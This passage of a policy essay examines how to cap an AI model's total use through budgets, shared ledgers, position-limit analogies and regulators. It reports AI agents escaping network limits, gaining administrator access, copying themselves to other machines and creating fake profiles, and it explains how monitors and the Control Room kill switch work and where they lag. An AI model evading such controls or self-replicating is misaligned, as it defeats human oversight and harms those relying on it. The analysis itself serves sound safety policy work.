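A better compromise is for a central ledger to issue the budget in small blocks. Suppose each site gets $100,000 at a time and receives another block when it has spent the last. A site spending $2,000 a second uses up a block in 50 seconds. The ledger deducts each block from the budget on issue, so the total never exceeds B, and at most $500,000 sits unused across the five sites. If the ledger fails, the sites can keep working for up to 50 seconds. The ledger also handles one message per block instead of one per request.

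The same method would work for resellers. Anthropic could issue Google a block of tokens, and Google would refuse requests once it had used them up. Google would not have to tell Anthropic who its customers were, but Anthropic would still need a way to audit Google's count, since Google would earn money on any tokens it left out.

OpenAI has already built much of what it would need to enforce one total across its customers. ZenML's *Real-Time Access Control and Credit System for High-Scale LLM Products* describes a distributed system that tracks use and balances for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Sora, its video generator. The system decides in real time whether a customer may continue, and it doesn't charge twice for a repeated message. It keeps a balance for each customer rather than a total for the model, but its existence suggests that fast and accurate counting isn't the main obstacle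 to a cap.

### The nearest existing limits

Google partly treats successive versions of a model as one. For Claude models launched after 26 May 2026, Google Cloud's *Quotas for Anthropic Claude models* sets out a shared quota for each of four families: Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable. Requests to any of these newer Opus models count against the same Opus quota, so a new release doesn't bring a fresh allowance. This avoids one of the main problems with defining a model by its version name.

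The quotas are much narrower in other respects. Google keeps separate counts for its global service and for each multi-region service, such as those for the United States and the European Union. A customer who uses all three has three Opus quotas, and using up one doesn't affect the others. Google shows the quotas project by project, and a customer can ask for a higher quota. Like other rate limits, the quotas don't cap a customer's total use.

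To turn these quotas into a cap on Opus, Google would have to add up every project's use at every location, and Anthropic would have to add that total to the use it sells directly and through other resellers. Google could keep its current definition of a family.

Anthropic applies a broader limit to data leaving its secure systems. *Activating ASL3 protections* (Anthropic, May 2025) says the limit is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. The weights make up a very large file, so a thief limited to a slow transfer rate would need a long time to copy it, and unusual traffic may reveal the theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it out at 1 megabyte a second would take 23 days.

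This kind of rate limit applies to all the data sent out, whichever program sends it. A thief gains nothing by dividing a file among a thousand programs, because they all share the same limit. Such a limit works when the protected systems have little need to send much data out, just as OpenAI's agents had little need to write to the shared software service in July.

Anthropic couldn't set such a low limit on the answers it sends customers. A model that writes 100 million tokens a second sends out roughly 400 megabytes a second, enough to transfer the whole 2-terabyte file in under an hour and a half. The control therefore protects the weights but doesn't limit how much customers' agents do. Anthropic's full security report lists the control alongside two-party authorisation, a form of separation of duties for staff.

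Developers come closest to limiting the number of customers when they restrict a release. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI limits some of its strongest abilities to vetted experts through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind model for the life sciences. If a developer admits 50 organisations and gives each a firm budget of b, the total can't exceed 50 × b. Unlike the company with the fifty purchasing agents, the developer decides how many participants there are.

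Releasing a model only to selected partners caps the total only if each partner has a firm budget. Otherwise, a single large partner could run as many agents as it could pay for. The restriction may also be temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models to selected partners first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The total would become open-ended again once anyone could sign up.

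### What OpenAI stopped after July

OpenAI's response to the July attack shows how much a developer can halt on its own authority. It immediately paused all runs of its most capable models in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff checked each job before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

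OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

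An hour is a long time for a spending cap, because the five sites in the example would charge $36 million in that time. A counter that automatically refuses requests could stop them as soon as the budget ran out, but it couldn't detect a dangerous action that was well within the budget.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said that the figure reflected internal research and that OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost on to customers. A developer with a fixed supply of chips that monitored everything at that rate would have to cut its service by about 17%. A cap on tokens would need far less computing power, because the servers already count them. A cap on actions would need an amount in between, since software would have to read each tool call but not necessarily the model's internal activity.

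A developer can detect a problem quickly and still be slow to stop it. On 20 September an agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert was in the most serious category, that was about five times as long as the August rules allowed. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

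OpenAI has since made stopping a job much quicker. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all jobs running models for research and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, explains how this system fits into the company's wider safeguards. If the monitors find that a research model has reached the internet, they alert security staff and pause the work automatically, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

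A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's number. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and blocks the request if it doesn't. This works even if the researcher who wrote the job didn't include a way to end it. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software blocks requests from all the jobs Control Room covers until it is working again.

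The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers keep a temporary copy of each job's permission instead of checking with Control Room every time. Sites that compare their counts only at intervals have the same problem. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which matters more for large jobs. OpenAI once assigned 10,000 agents to a single mathematics problem. If each produced 100 tokens a second, they could write another 35 million tokens before the stop took full effect. Programs that the agents had already started might also keep running after the models stopped.

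Control Room has most of what a cap on research use would need, including a checkpoint that every job must pass and a rule to refuse when in doubt. OpenAI would have to add a shared budget and check it in the same step as each job's permission. For now, a monitor or staff member has to single out a job to stop it, so a thousand harmless-looking jobs could together use far more than anyone intended without any being stopped.

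The system covers research rather than customers. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI considers the service it runs for customers already more centralised, with its own means of taking a model offline. Taking a model offline would stop a runaway fleet, but it would also cut off every hospital and bank using that model.

A cap could give the developer milder options. When the budget ran low, the developer could refuse requests that let the model use tools but keep answering ordinary questions. It could also reserve part of the budget for agents that had already begun a task, because stopping halfway can do damage. For example, an agent that has deleted a customer's old records but not yet written the new ones should probably be allowed to finish.

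### Splitting use over many accounts

In the best-documented case of large-scale account splitting, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on its answers. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

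The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. At 50 requests a minute, the limit for Anthropic's lowest standard tier in May 2026, one account could make that many in 13 minutes. A limit on each account low enough to interfere with the campaigns would also have blocked many honest customers.

The companies may have needed so many accounts at least as much to hide who they were as to get around rate limits. At the 4,000 requests a minute that Anthropic allowed its top standard tier in May, a single account could have made 16 million requests in under three days, and Anthropic says the campaigns also violated its regional restrictions.

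A cap on the model's total would count every account's requests together, so splitting requests across accounts wouldn't help anyone escape it. But such a cap would have had little effect on these campaigns because they were small compared with normal use. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, all 16 million exchanges produced 32 billion tokens. OpenAI's models handled that many every few minutes in October 2025.

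False accounts are more useful for taking other customers' share of the budget. Under Mohammadi's limit of 5% of the budget for each participant, somebody with twenty accounts could use all of it. Even if the limit were 0.01%, an attacker with 24,000 accounts would have a combined allowance of more than twice the budget.

A developer can respond by checking customers' identities more carefully or by looking for accounts that act together. OpenAI looks for such accounts after releasing a model. 日本時事新聞 reports that AI agents and human staff look for customers involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying OpenAI's models, and for cases where a model itself misbehaves. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which isn't possible with a limit applied to one account. However, the accounts may already have used the budget by the time they are investigated.

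If investigators find a group of accounts under common control, the developer could give the group one allowance. It would have to be careful not to group unrelated customers by mistake. For example, five hundred furniture makers using the same purchasing application would send similar instructions at similar times, and might look like one attacker with 500 accounts.

### Customers' privacy and the developer's income

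A developer can enforce a cap on tokens almost entirely with information it already collects for billing. A cap on actions requires more information, because software has to read what the agents are asking to buy, delete or send. The developer could limit the intrusion if the software classified each tool call, added an amount for it to the total and discarded the details. A hospital might accept this more readily than a system that kept its requests for later inspection.

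Privacy of this kind makes account splitting harder to detect. To tell whether 500 accounts belong to one attacker, investigators need to compare records such as payment details, network addresses and the text of requests. A developer could keep the text of requests private for customers whose identity it has verified and examine new or anonymous accounts more closely. This would be reasonable for businesses, but journalists and political dissidents might have good reasons not to identify themselves.

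EconoTimes reports that OpenAI already monitors its models in most uses inside and outside the company. A counter might therefore reveal little that this automated monitoring doesn't already. But letting an outside inspector verify the count would give a new party access to it. Publishing only the total would protect customers, but then nobody outside could check whether the developer had left some of them out.

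The developer's own interests are harder to deal with, because it loses money each time it turns away a paying customer to stay under a cap. OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit before 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI built the system that counts use of Codex and Sora partly so that customers who reached their limit could buy credits and continue, but the same system could enforce a cap.

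Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI accepted delays to its research after July, and it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Those decisions postponed sales, but enforcing a cap would be harder because the company would have to interrupt paying customers, who might move their agents to a rival the same day.

A developer that set its own cap could avoid the conflict by setting it well above the demand it expected. It could then truthfully report each year that its model had never exceeded the cap, even though the developer had never had to refuse a request to stay under it.

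## Enforcing a total across developers, open models and countries

A developer that enforces a strict cap gives its customers a reason to leave. If Anthropic refuses a furniture maker's purchasing agent because Claude has reached its cap, the furniture maker can send the same instructions to a model from OpenAI or Google, or download an open-weight model and run it on a rented machine. No company sees all of these requests, so nobody can add them up.

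### Where refused work goes

Suppose a model's agents want to place $500 million of orders in a day and the cap allows $300 million. The developer refuses R = $200 million of orders. If a share d of those orders moves to other models, the total that all agents buy falls by only

(1 − d) × R.

If 80% of the refused orders move, the total falls by $40 million, and other models place the remaining $160 million.

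Whether the cap has failed depends on which risk it was meant to reduce. Spreading a model's work across unrelated models limits the harm from a hidden fault in that model, but it does little to stop agents of every kind from reacting to the same price alert.

Displacement can even make things worse. Suppose that each displaced order does h times as much damage, on average, as it would have done under the original model. Then the cap reduces total damage only if

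d × h < 1.

If 80% of the orders blocked by a cap move to other models, the cap does more harm than good once those orders are more than 1.25 times as damaging as they would have been on the capped model. That could easily happen if customers move from a closely monitored model to an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has removed.

Customers can often switch to another model cheaply. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared models on simulated cyberattacks. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far. Gateways like Cloudflare's can also switch customers to another model automatically when a budget runs out.

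Some jobs use several models from the start. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial report that no single agent could write. One agent plans the report and has a second search for news and company filings. A third extracts figures from the filings, and a fourth analyses trends. If these agents ran on four developers' models, each developer would count only its own part of the job and might see nothing unusual in it.

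Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that general intelligence could first emerge from a network like this. Tests of individual models could miss it, so they suggest tracking which tasks groups of agents can do that no member can do alone. A cap on each model would also fail to account for abilities that only the group has.

### What the cap should attach to

A cap could instead follow the developer, the principal or the activity.

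| Cap attaches to | If work moves to a rival's model | Who could enforce it | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It escapes the cap | The developer | Switch models |
| Developer | It escapes the cap | The developer | Switch developers |
| Principal | It still counts | Companies that share customer records | Use more identities |
| Activity, such as card payments by agents | It still counts | The business that carries out the activity | Use another channel or pass for a human |

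A cap on each principal would stop the furniture maker from getting a new allowance at every developer. But it wouldn't limit the total across all principals, since each new one would add an allowance. Only a cap on an activity would both limit the total and cover every model, including open-weight ones, though it would also restrict the customers of careful developers.

The best arrangement is probably to combine limits on models with limits on activities. Each developer can cap its own model to guard against a hidden fault, because it knows which requests that model handled. Limits across developers would work better on activities, with a smaller limit for each principal so that none can use up the total.

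A proposal by Tomašev and colleagues would make part of this easier. They want every agent in a market, including agents created by other agents, to have an identity tied to a verified legal owner. An owner's limit could then cover agents that its own agents create on a rival developer's model. If an agent had no owner or a false one, there would be no one to hold to the limit.

### Open-weight and stolen models

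A cap on the models that developers serve themselves would not cover open-weight models, which aren't far behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models from 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

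Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar estimates. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on a broad index of abilities. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, a newer model, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the October estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Still, if the gap between closed and open-weight models stays near its present size, a cap on closed models would cover any given level of ability for only about half a year before people could get it from an uncapped model.

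These models can also do damage on a small budget. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. No plausible cap on total spending or computing power would prevent attacks this cheap.

Restricting open-weight models would hurt defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company relying on a capped model could run out of budget in the middle of an attack while the attacker's open-weight model kept running.

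Stolen weights would cause the same problem without the delay, because the thief could have the newest model. The developer might learn of the theft but couldn't count the copies. A thief would still need chips, so limits at cloud companies could restrict copies that the developer can't reach.

### Agents that pay for and copy themselves

An agent might also keep itself running with no person in charge. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe one that earns money, rents machines, copies itself to them and adapts when conditions change. It can pay its own way once

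E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue and C is the cost of its model, tools, machines, transaction fees and failed attempts. It becomes hard to shut down once it starts new copies faster than others can remove them. If it starts twelve copies a day and cloud companies remove ten, it gains two a day.

The evidence that agents can break even is weak. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. That would leave a profit of about $32, but the two figures come from different systems, and the source for the earnings is a LinkedIn post. In a 2025 test of freelance projects, agents completed only 2.5% from start to finish. Models have improved a great deal since then, so agents can probably earn more now than that result suggests.

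How the copies hold their money matters for a cap. If they all draw on one wallet, its balance limits their total spending, and freezing it could stop them all. If each copy has its own wallet, nothing limits their total spending. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to come first because they let the agents' creator collect the profits.

Tests of whether models can copy themselves show rapid progress under easy conditions. In *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests, leading models could rent cloud machines and take model weights from systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and establish a lasting presence on the machines. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success rates on its self-replication tests rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had no evidence of models spontaneously trying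 to copy themselves, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues told agents to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of a model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it copied an open-weight model because it had no access to its own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in only 6%.

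In one run, the Qwen model took 2 hours and 41 minutes to copy itself to three more machines in succession, in three countries. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. But the researchers had supplied the machines, put suitable chips in them and left each with an easily exploited weakness and no defences. Outside a test, an agent would have to find machines with such chips, and their owners would probably notice the unauthorised use.

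The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, concluded that AI systems had shown only in certain laboratory settings that they could persist despite attempts to shut them down. That still seems right. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote in October that agents had broken out of confinement and into other systems, but a full escape remained hypothetical. People who run open-weight models are a more immediate problem for a cap than agents that run themselves.

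However, agents could also lose their owners without escaping. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to raise money and create successors. If an agent's owner dies or loses the keys, the agent can keep trading, but there is no longer anyone to hold responsible under a cap on its principal.

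In a work of speculative fiction, Hu and Fangting imagine a rule requiring every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. An agent gets around the rule by paying people to pass identity checks on its behalf, which makes it its own heir. Agents have already tried simpler deceptions. Fortune (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles in AISI's tests, though a fake profile on a website is much easier to create than a bank account.

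### How futures markets add up accounts

Financial regulators already enforce totals across competing firms. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as corn, at a set price on a later date. US *position limits* restrict how many contracts one person may hold, so that no trader can dominate a market. The limit applies to a trader's total across all brokers, because otherwise a trader could get around it by opening an account with another broker.

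The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, therefore adds accounts together. Its *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) set out the policy for nine agricultural commodities, and the commission has since extended its limits to energy and metals. CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, explains in *Position Limits* that a person's total includes every account whose trading they control, directly or indirectly, and every account in which they have a stake of 10% or more.

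Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts and a trader holds 600 through one broker and 500 through another. Each broker sees a position below the limit, but the trader holds 1,100 in total and has broken the rule. A trader with a stake in a company that trades independently can file for an exemption from counting the company's positions toward the trader's total.

The same test would stop an owner from getting extra spending limits by founding more companies run by agents. Under a 10% ownership rule, all of an owner's companies would share one limit. Argentina's Congress has considered such companies, and according to Hadfield and colleagues, Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026.

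After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress also told the CFTC to limit swaps (privately negotiated contracts) that are economically equivalent to futures, to stop traders from escaping limits by switching products. A similar rule for agents would count an order the same way whether the agent paid by card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

One part of the CFTC's rule addresses a problem similar to that of copies. Daly and Preiserowicz, in *Recent CFTC Rule Changes That Affect Hedge and Private Equity Fund Managers*, describe how the commission extended control to cover "substantially identical" trading. Anyone who holds or controls positions in several accounts or funds with nearly the same strategy must add them up, even if an exemption would otherwise apply. But the same person must hold or control the positions, so 100,000 strangers using the same strategy would each have a separate limit.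 Futures law is therefore a good guide to capping one principal, but it offers no precedent for a combined cap on all customers of one AI model.

### Who checks the total, and when

No broker checks a trader's total position across all other brokers before accepting an order. The trader must track that total and stay within the limit. Brokers and clearing firms send the Commodity Futures Trading Commission daily reports on large positions and tell it who owns and controls the accounts. The commission can punish a trader who exceeds the limit.

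US stock market regulators use a similar method to identify large traders. Under SEC Rule 13h-1, adopted in 2011, anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a month, must register with the SEC. The SEC issues the trader an identification number, which the trader must give to its brokers. They record the number with the trader's transactions and supply the records to the SEC on request. The number doesn't limit trading, but it lets investigators combine a trader's activity across all its brokers, which no single broker can see.

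The rule that the SEC enforced against Knight Capital also requires brokers to check preset limits before each order, but each broker counts only the orders that pass through its own systems. Finance combines these immediate checks by each firm with a slower check across all firms.

A cap on all the agents acting for one principal could work the same way. The furniture maker can know what its agents buy in total through Claude, GPT and an open-weight model, although none of the developers can. A law could require it to track that total and hold it responsible for exceeding the cap, while banks reported its large purchases. No one could keep a similar total for all copies of a model, because no one knows everything that the model's customers do.

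### What agents lack

Position limits depend on legal identity. The 10% ownership test works because companies have owners on record and brokers verify their customers. Most agents act for a customer whose billing details the developer has, but someone running an open-weight model with a cryptocurrency wallet may never have to give a name.

Futures markets also have *few venues*. Most trading in a given US futures contract happens on one exchange, which passes every trade to a clearing house. Agents' card payments and use of rented chips also go through a fairly small number of companies, but agents can send messages or change records on millions of websites.

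Brokers and banks need a licence and can lose it if they ignore the rules, but AI developers and most websites don't need one.

*Penalties* are the hardest part to transfer. A fine can deter the furniture maker, but not an agent without an owner. Qu and colleagues suggest making such agents' assets available for seizure and requiring the agents to carry insurance or post a bond. People who enable or profit from the agents would remain liable. Tomašev and colleagues would have agents deposit money before taking on high-stakes work and forfeit it if they behave maliciously or negligently. A deposit probably wouldn't deter an agent whose operator expects to gain more from an attack than the agent would forfeit.

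### A ledger that developers share

A single developer could issue a budget in blocks across its data centres. One design would extend this method to several developers, with a neutral organisation holding the total budget and issuing part of it to each.

Suppose the developers share a budget of $1 billion a day for agents' purchases, which a common ledger issues in blocks. When a developer uses up its block, it asks for another. Once the ledger has issued the whole $1 billion, a customer whom one developer refuses can switch to another only until that developer's current block runs out. This would stop customers from getting around the cap by switching among participating developers, and it could act within seconds.

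Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers could join too, which would leave out only models on private machines. But developers would still have trouble counting purchases, since they often don't know whether an order went through. Limiting each principal would also require matching customers across rival companies. The organisation could compare coded identifiers instead of names, but a customer who registered differently with each developer would look like several customers.

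A single ledger would also be an attractive target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central systems that govern agents, then disable those systems or use them as weapons. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents twice gained administrator control of a shared service in 2026.

### Reports to a public body

Developers could instead report their totals to a public body, much as brokers report to the CFTC, so rivals wouldn't have to see each other's figures. The body would add up the totals, look for principals who appear in several reports, and penalise anyone who exceeded a limit.

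Daily reports would suit things that build up slowly, such as the money agents hold or the accounts they control, but they would not stop a burst of orders that ends within an hour. The model deployment cards that Hadfield and colleagues propose might come out only once a quarter, with some of the information restricted to auditors or regulators. That is far too slow to enforce a cap, but a few quarters of figures would show what normal use looks like, which anyone setting a cap would need to know first.

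Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend keeping some triggers secret, as financial auditors do. A secret trigger is reasonable for starting an investigation but would be a poor way to run a cap, because an honest company couldn't plan around a limit it didn't know.

### Limits where agents meet the world

Banks, cloud companies and large websites could apply limits themselves, whichever model an agent used. Qu and colleagues favour measures of this kind because agents that can move between countries and cloud companies are hard to regulate directly. They suggest watching for unusual patterns in how programs rent machines, adding costs to fully automated activity, and checking for humans in sensitive settings. Hadfield and colleagues would require agents to provide more information to open bank accounts, rent AI chips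 or synthesise biological materials.

The same approach would cover agents with no owner. Hu and Fangting expect control of such agents to shift to the services they use. Companies that issue stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency) could freeze an agent's funds, and websites could stop listing it. These measures would limit what the agent could do, but it would still exist.

Each business would see only its own part of the total. A public body could set the banks' limits so that they added up to the total it wanted, or the banks could draw blocks of the total from one shared ledger. Either way, agents that pass for humans would still escape the cap.

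Tomašev and colleagues come closest to a cap across developers. They propose agent markets that are partly sealed off from the internet and the ordinary financial system. If one group of agents took too much computing power or created new agents too quickly, the market would isolate the group and impose strict quotas on it. Circuit breakers would slow particular agents down or, in an emergency, pause all non-essential activity. They also want to stop any agent, owner or group from gaining an outsized share of power and computing resources.

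These ideas limit concentration within a market, but even together they don't set a single cap on everything a model does. They give no figures, and they depend on isolating the market from the outside world, where agents already shop and write code. They would be easier to try inside one company or on one trading platform.

Of the three designs, limits at banks, cloud companies and websites seem the best basis for a total across developers, because only they apply to open-weight models on private machines. Daily reports could then show whether the separate limits were holding. A shared ledger would be faster, but it would require rivals to coordinate how much they sell.

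### When rivals agree on a limit

Competition law exists largely to stop that kind of coordination. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a simple agreement between rivals to restrict output as one of the clearest violations. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit production among those it prohibits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to limit how much of their agents' work they sell, prices would probably rise and all three could profit.

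A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and left it to Congress to make exceptions. EU law is somewhat more flexible. It allows some restrictive agreements that bring enough benefit to consumers, but the companies would have to show that the restriction was indispensable and left real competition in place.

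If the companies divided the budget according to past sales, they would lock in their current market shares, and a new developer would have to ask its rivals for permission to grow. Each company could also see from the ledger how busy the others were, unless a neutral operator kept the records secret. Even then, the rivals would still have agreed to limit their sales.

Developers would face less risk under competition law if a statute set the limit and each of them complied separately. They can lobby together for such a statute. They can also share information about attacks or agree on a common format for labelling agents, and both are much easier to defend than agreeing on a quantity. A bank that sets its own limit on what agents may spend through its accounts has made no agreement with a rival, but a joint decision by all the large banks would raise the same concerns.

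### The case for partial coverage

A cap can be useful even if it doesn't cover every model. Suppose agents normally buy $1 billion of goods a day and a false price alert would raise that to $5 billion. Developers that serve 90% of the market cap their agents' total purchases at 20% above normal, or $1.08 billion. Purchases by the other 10% rise to $500 million. If no users switch to uncapped agents, the total is $1.58 billion instead of $5 billion.

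In this example, the capped developers have refused $3.42 billion of orders. If a quarter of those orders move to uncapped models, the total rises to about $2.4 billion, still less than half of what it would have been without the cap. If they all move, the cap doesn't reduce the total. For the cap to work, switching therefore has to be slow compared with the burst. That is plausible for a company that would need to open a new account and test another model, but not for one whose gateway switches automatically. Gateways would therefore need to join the scheme and refuse to reroute orders that a safety cap had blocked.

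This argument is much weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can start with an uncapped model. Partial coverage would still force the attacker to find chips and use a model some months behind the best. That may stop a small-time criminal, but a government could easily do both.

A cap on American developers alone would give customers everywhere a reason to switch to Chinese models, which include GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen, three of the leading open-weight families. The Next Web reports that even the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models leaves out open-weight ones. Tomašev and colleagues want international standards that leave no safe haven for misaligned agents, but governments that compete over AI would have to agree to them.

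Even without that agreement, a country can act on the activities that its own institutions handle. An American bank can refuse an agent's payment whether the model came from California or Beijing, and a European hospital can limit what any agent does on its network. The CFTC enforces US position limits on corn even though they don't apply to the separate corn contracts on the exchange in Dalian, China.

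## Who sets the limit and who may raise it

The CFTC can limit positions in corn because Congress gave it that authority. Nobody has similar authority over the total use of an AI model, and whoever got it would gain a good deal of power. The size of the cap determines how much work customers can do with the model, and whoever grants exceptions decides which customers may continue after total use reaches the cap.

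### Setting the number and raising it

A furniture maker can set a budget for its own agents by deciding how much it is willing to lose. But losses from all of a model's agents would fall on thousands of customers and on people who never used the model, and nobody can simply declare how much loss those people should tolerate. It is easier to start from normal use and add a margin. If a model's agents place $400 million of orders on a busy day, a 20% margin gives a cap of $480 million. That cap would stop an unusual burst of orders, but anyone who sets it this way is assuming that the present level is safe.

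Somebody must decide what evidence would justify a higher limit. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay from 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) thinks this amounts to having no limits. A cap on total use could also amount to no limit if developers supplied all the evidence and nobody had the power to reject it.

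A record without accidents would be weak evidence. If each day carries an independent chance p of a serious incident, the chance of n days without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is 5% when p is about 3/n. Ninety quiet days therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 3.3% a day, and a risk of 3.3% a day would mean about twelve incidents a year. Ruling out more than one a year would take about three years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. A quiet record under a small cap also reveals little about a larger one, since bursts grow with the number of agents. Tests of the controls would reveal more. An inspector could flood the ledger with simultaneous requests, cut a data centre off from it, and time how long a halt takes.

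Developers would constantly press for increases. If demand grew 4.6-fold in a year, as inference capacity did in Li's figures, the cap would have to rise by 46% every quarter to keep up. One way to resist that pressure is to make each increase expire after a few months unless the developer justifies it again.

Emergency exceptions need faster decisions than appeals. A hospital that runs out of budget at night needs somebody on duty to answer within minutes. A developer that thinks the whole cap is too low can wait weeks for a proper hearing.

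### What each candidate knows and gains

| Who decides | What it knows | What it gains from a high limit | What it gains from a low limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tokens, requested actions, its own test results | More sales | Less liability |
| Customer | What its own agents did and lost | More work done | Less harm from other customers' agents |
| Industry body | Whatever its members share | More sales for members | Higher prices, fewer newcomers |
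| Regulator | Whatever the law makes companies report | Fewer complaints from industry | Less blame after an accident |
| Court | Evidence that the parties bring | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

The developer knows the most about its model, but it also loses the most sales when a cap is low. Anthropic recently set itself a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the difference to investors' pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and the company has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

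Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models followed, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under Amodei's own recommendation. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which is a fair reason for choosing a shorter period but also a good reason not to let each developer choose its own cap.

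Outside inspectors help only if somebody has to act on what they find. Amodei compares METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A regulator would have that power, but it would probably lean toward a low limit, because people notice accidents but rarely notice the work that a low limit prevents.

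Dividing the decisions is probably the best arrangement. A regulator could set the overall cap using figures that developers must report, the developer could enforce it, customers could set lower limits for themselves, and a court could review the regulator's decisions.

### The US proposals of 2026

American lawmakers and AI companies spent much of 2026 arguing over when the government may stop a model. Their proposals concern dangerous models and the pace of development, and none would cap the total use of a model that had passed its tests. According to Quartz, the rules Anthropic proposed in June, for example, address biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that accelerates AI development.

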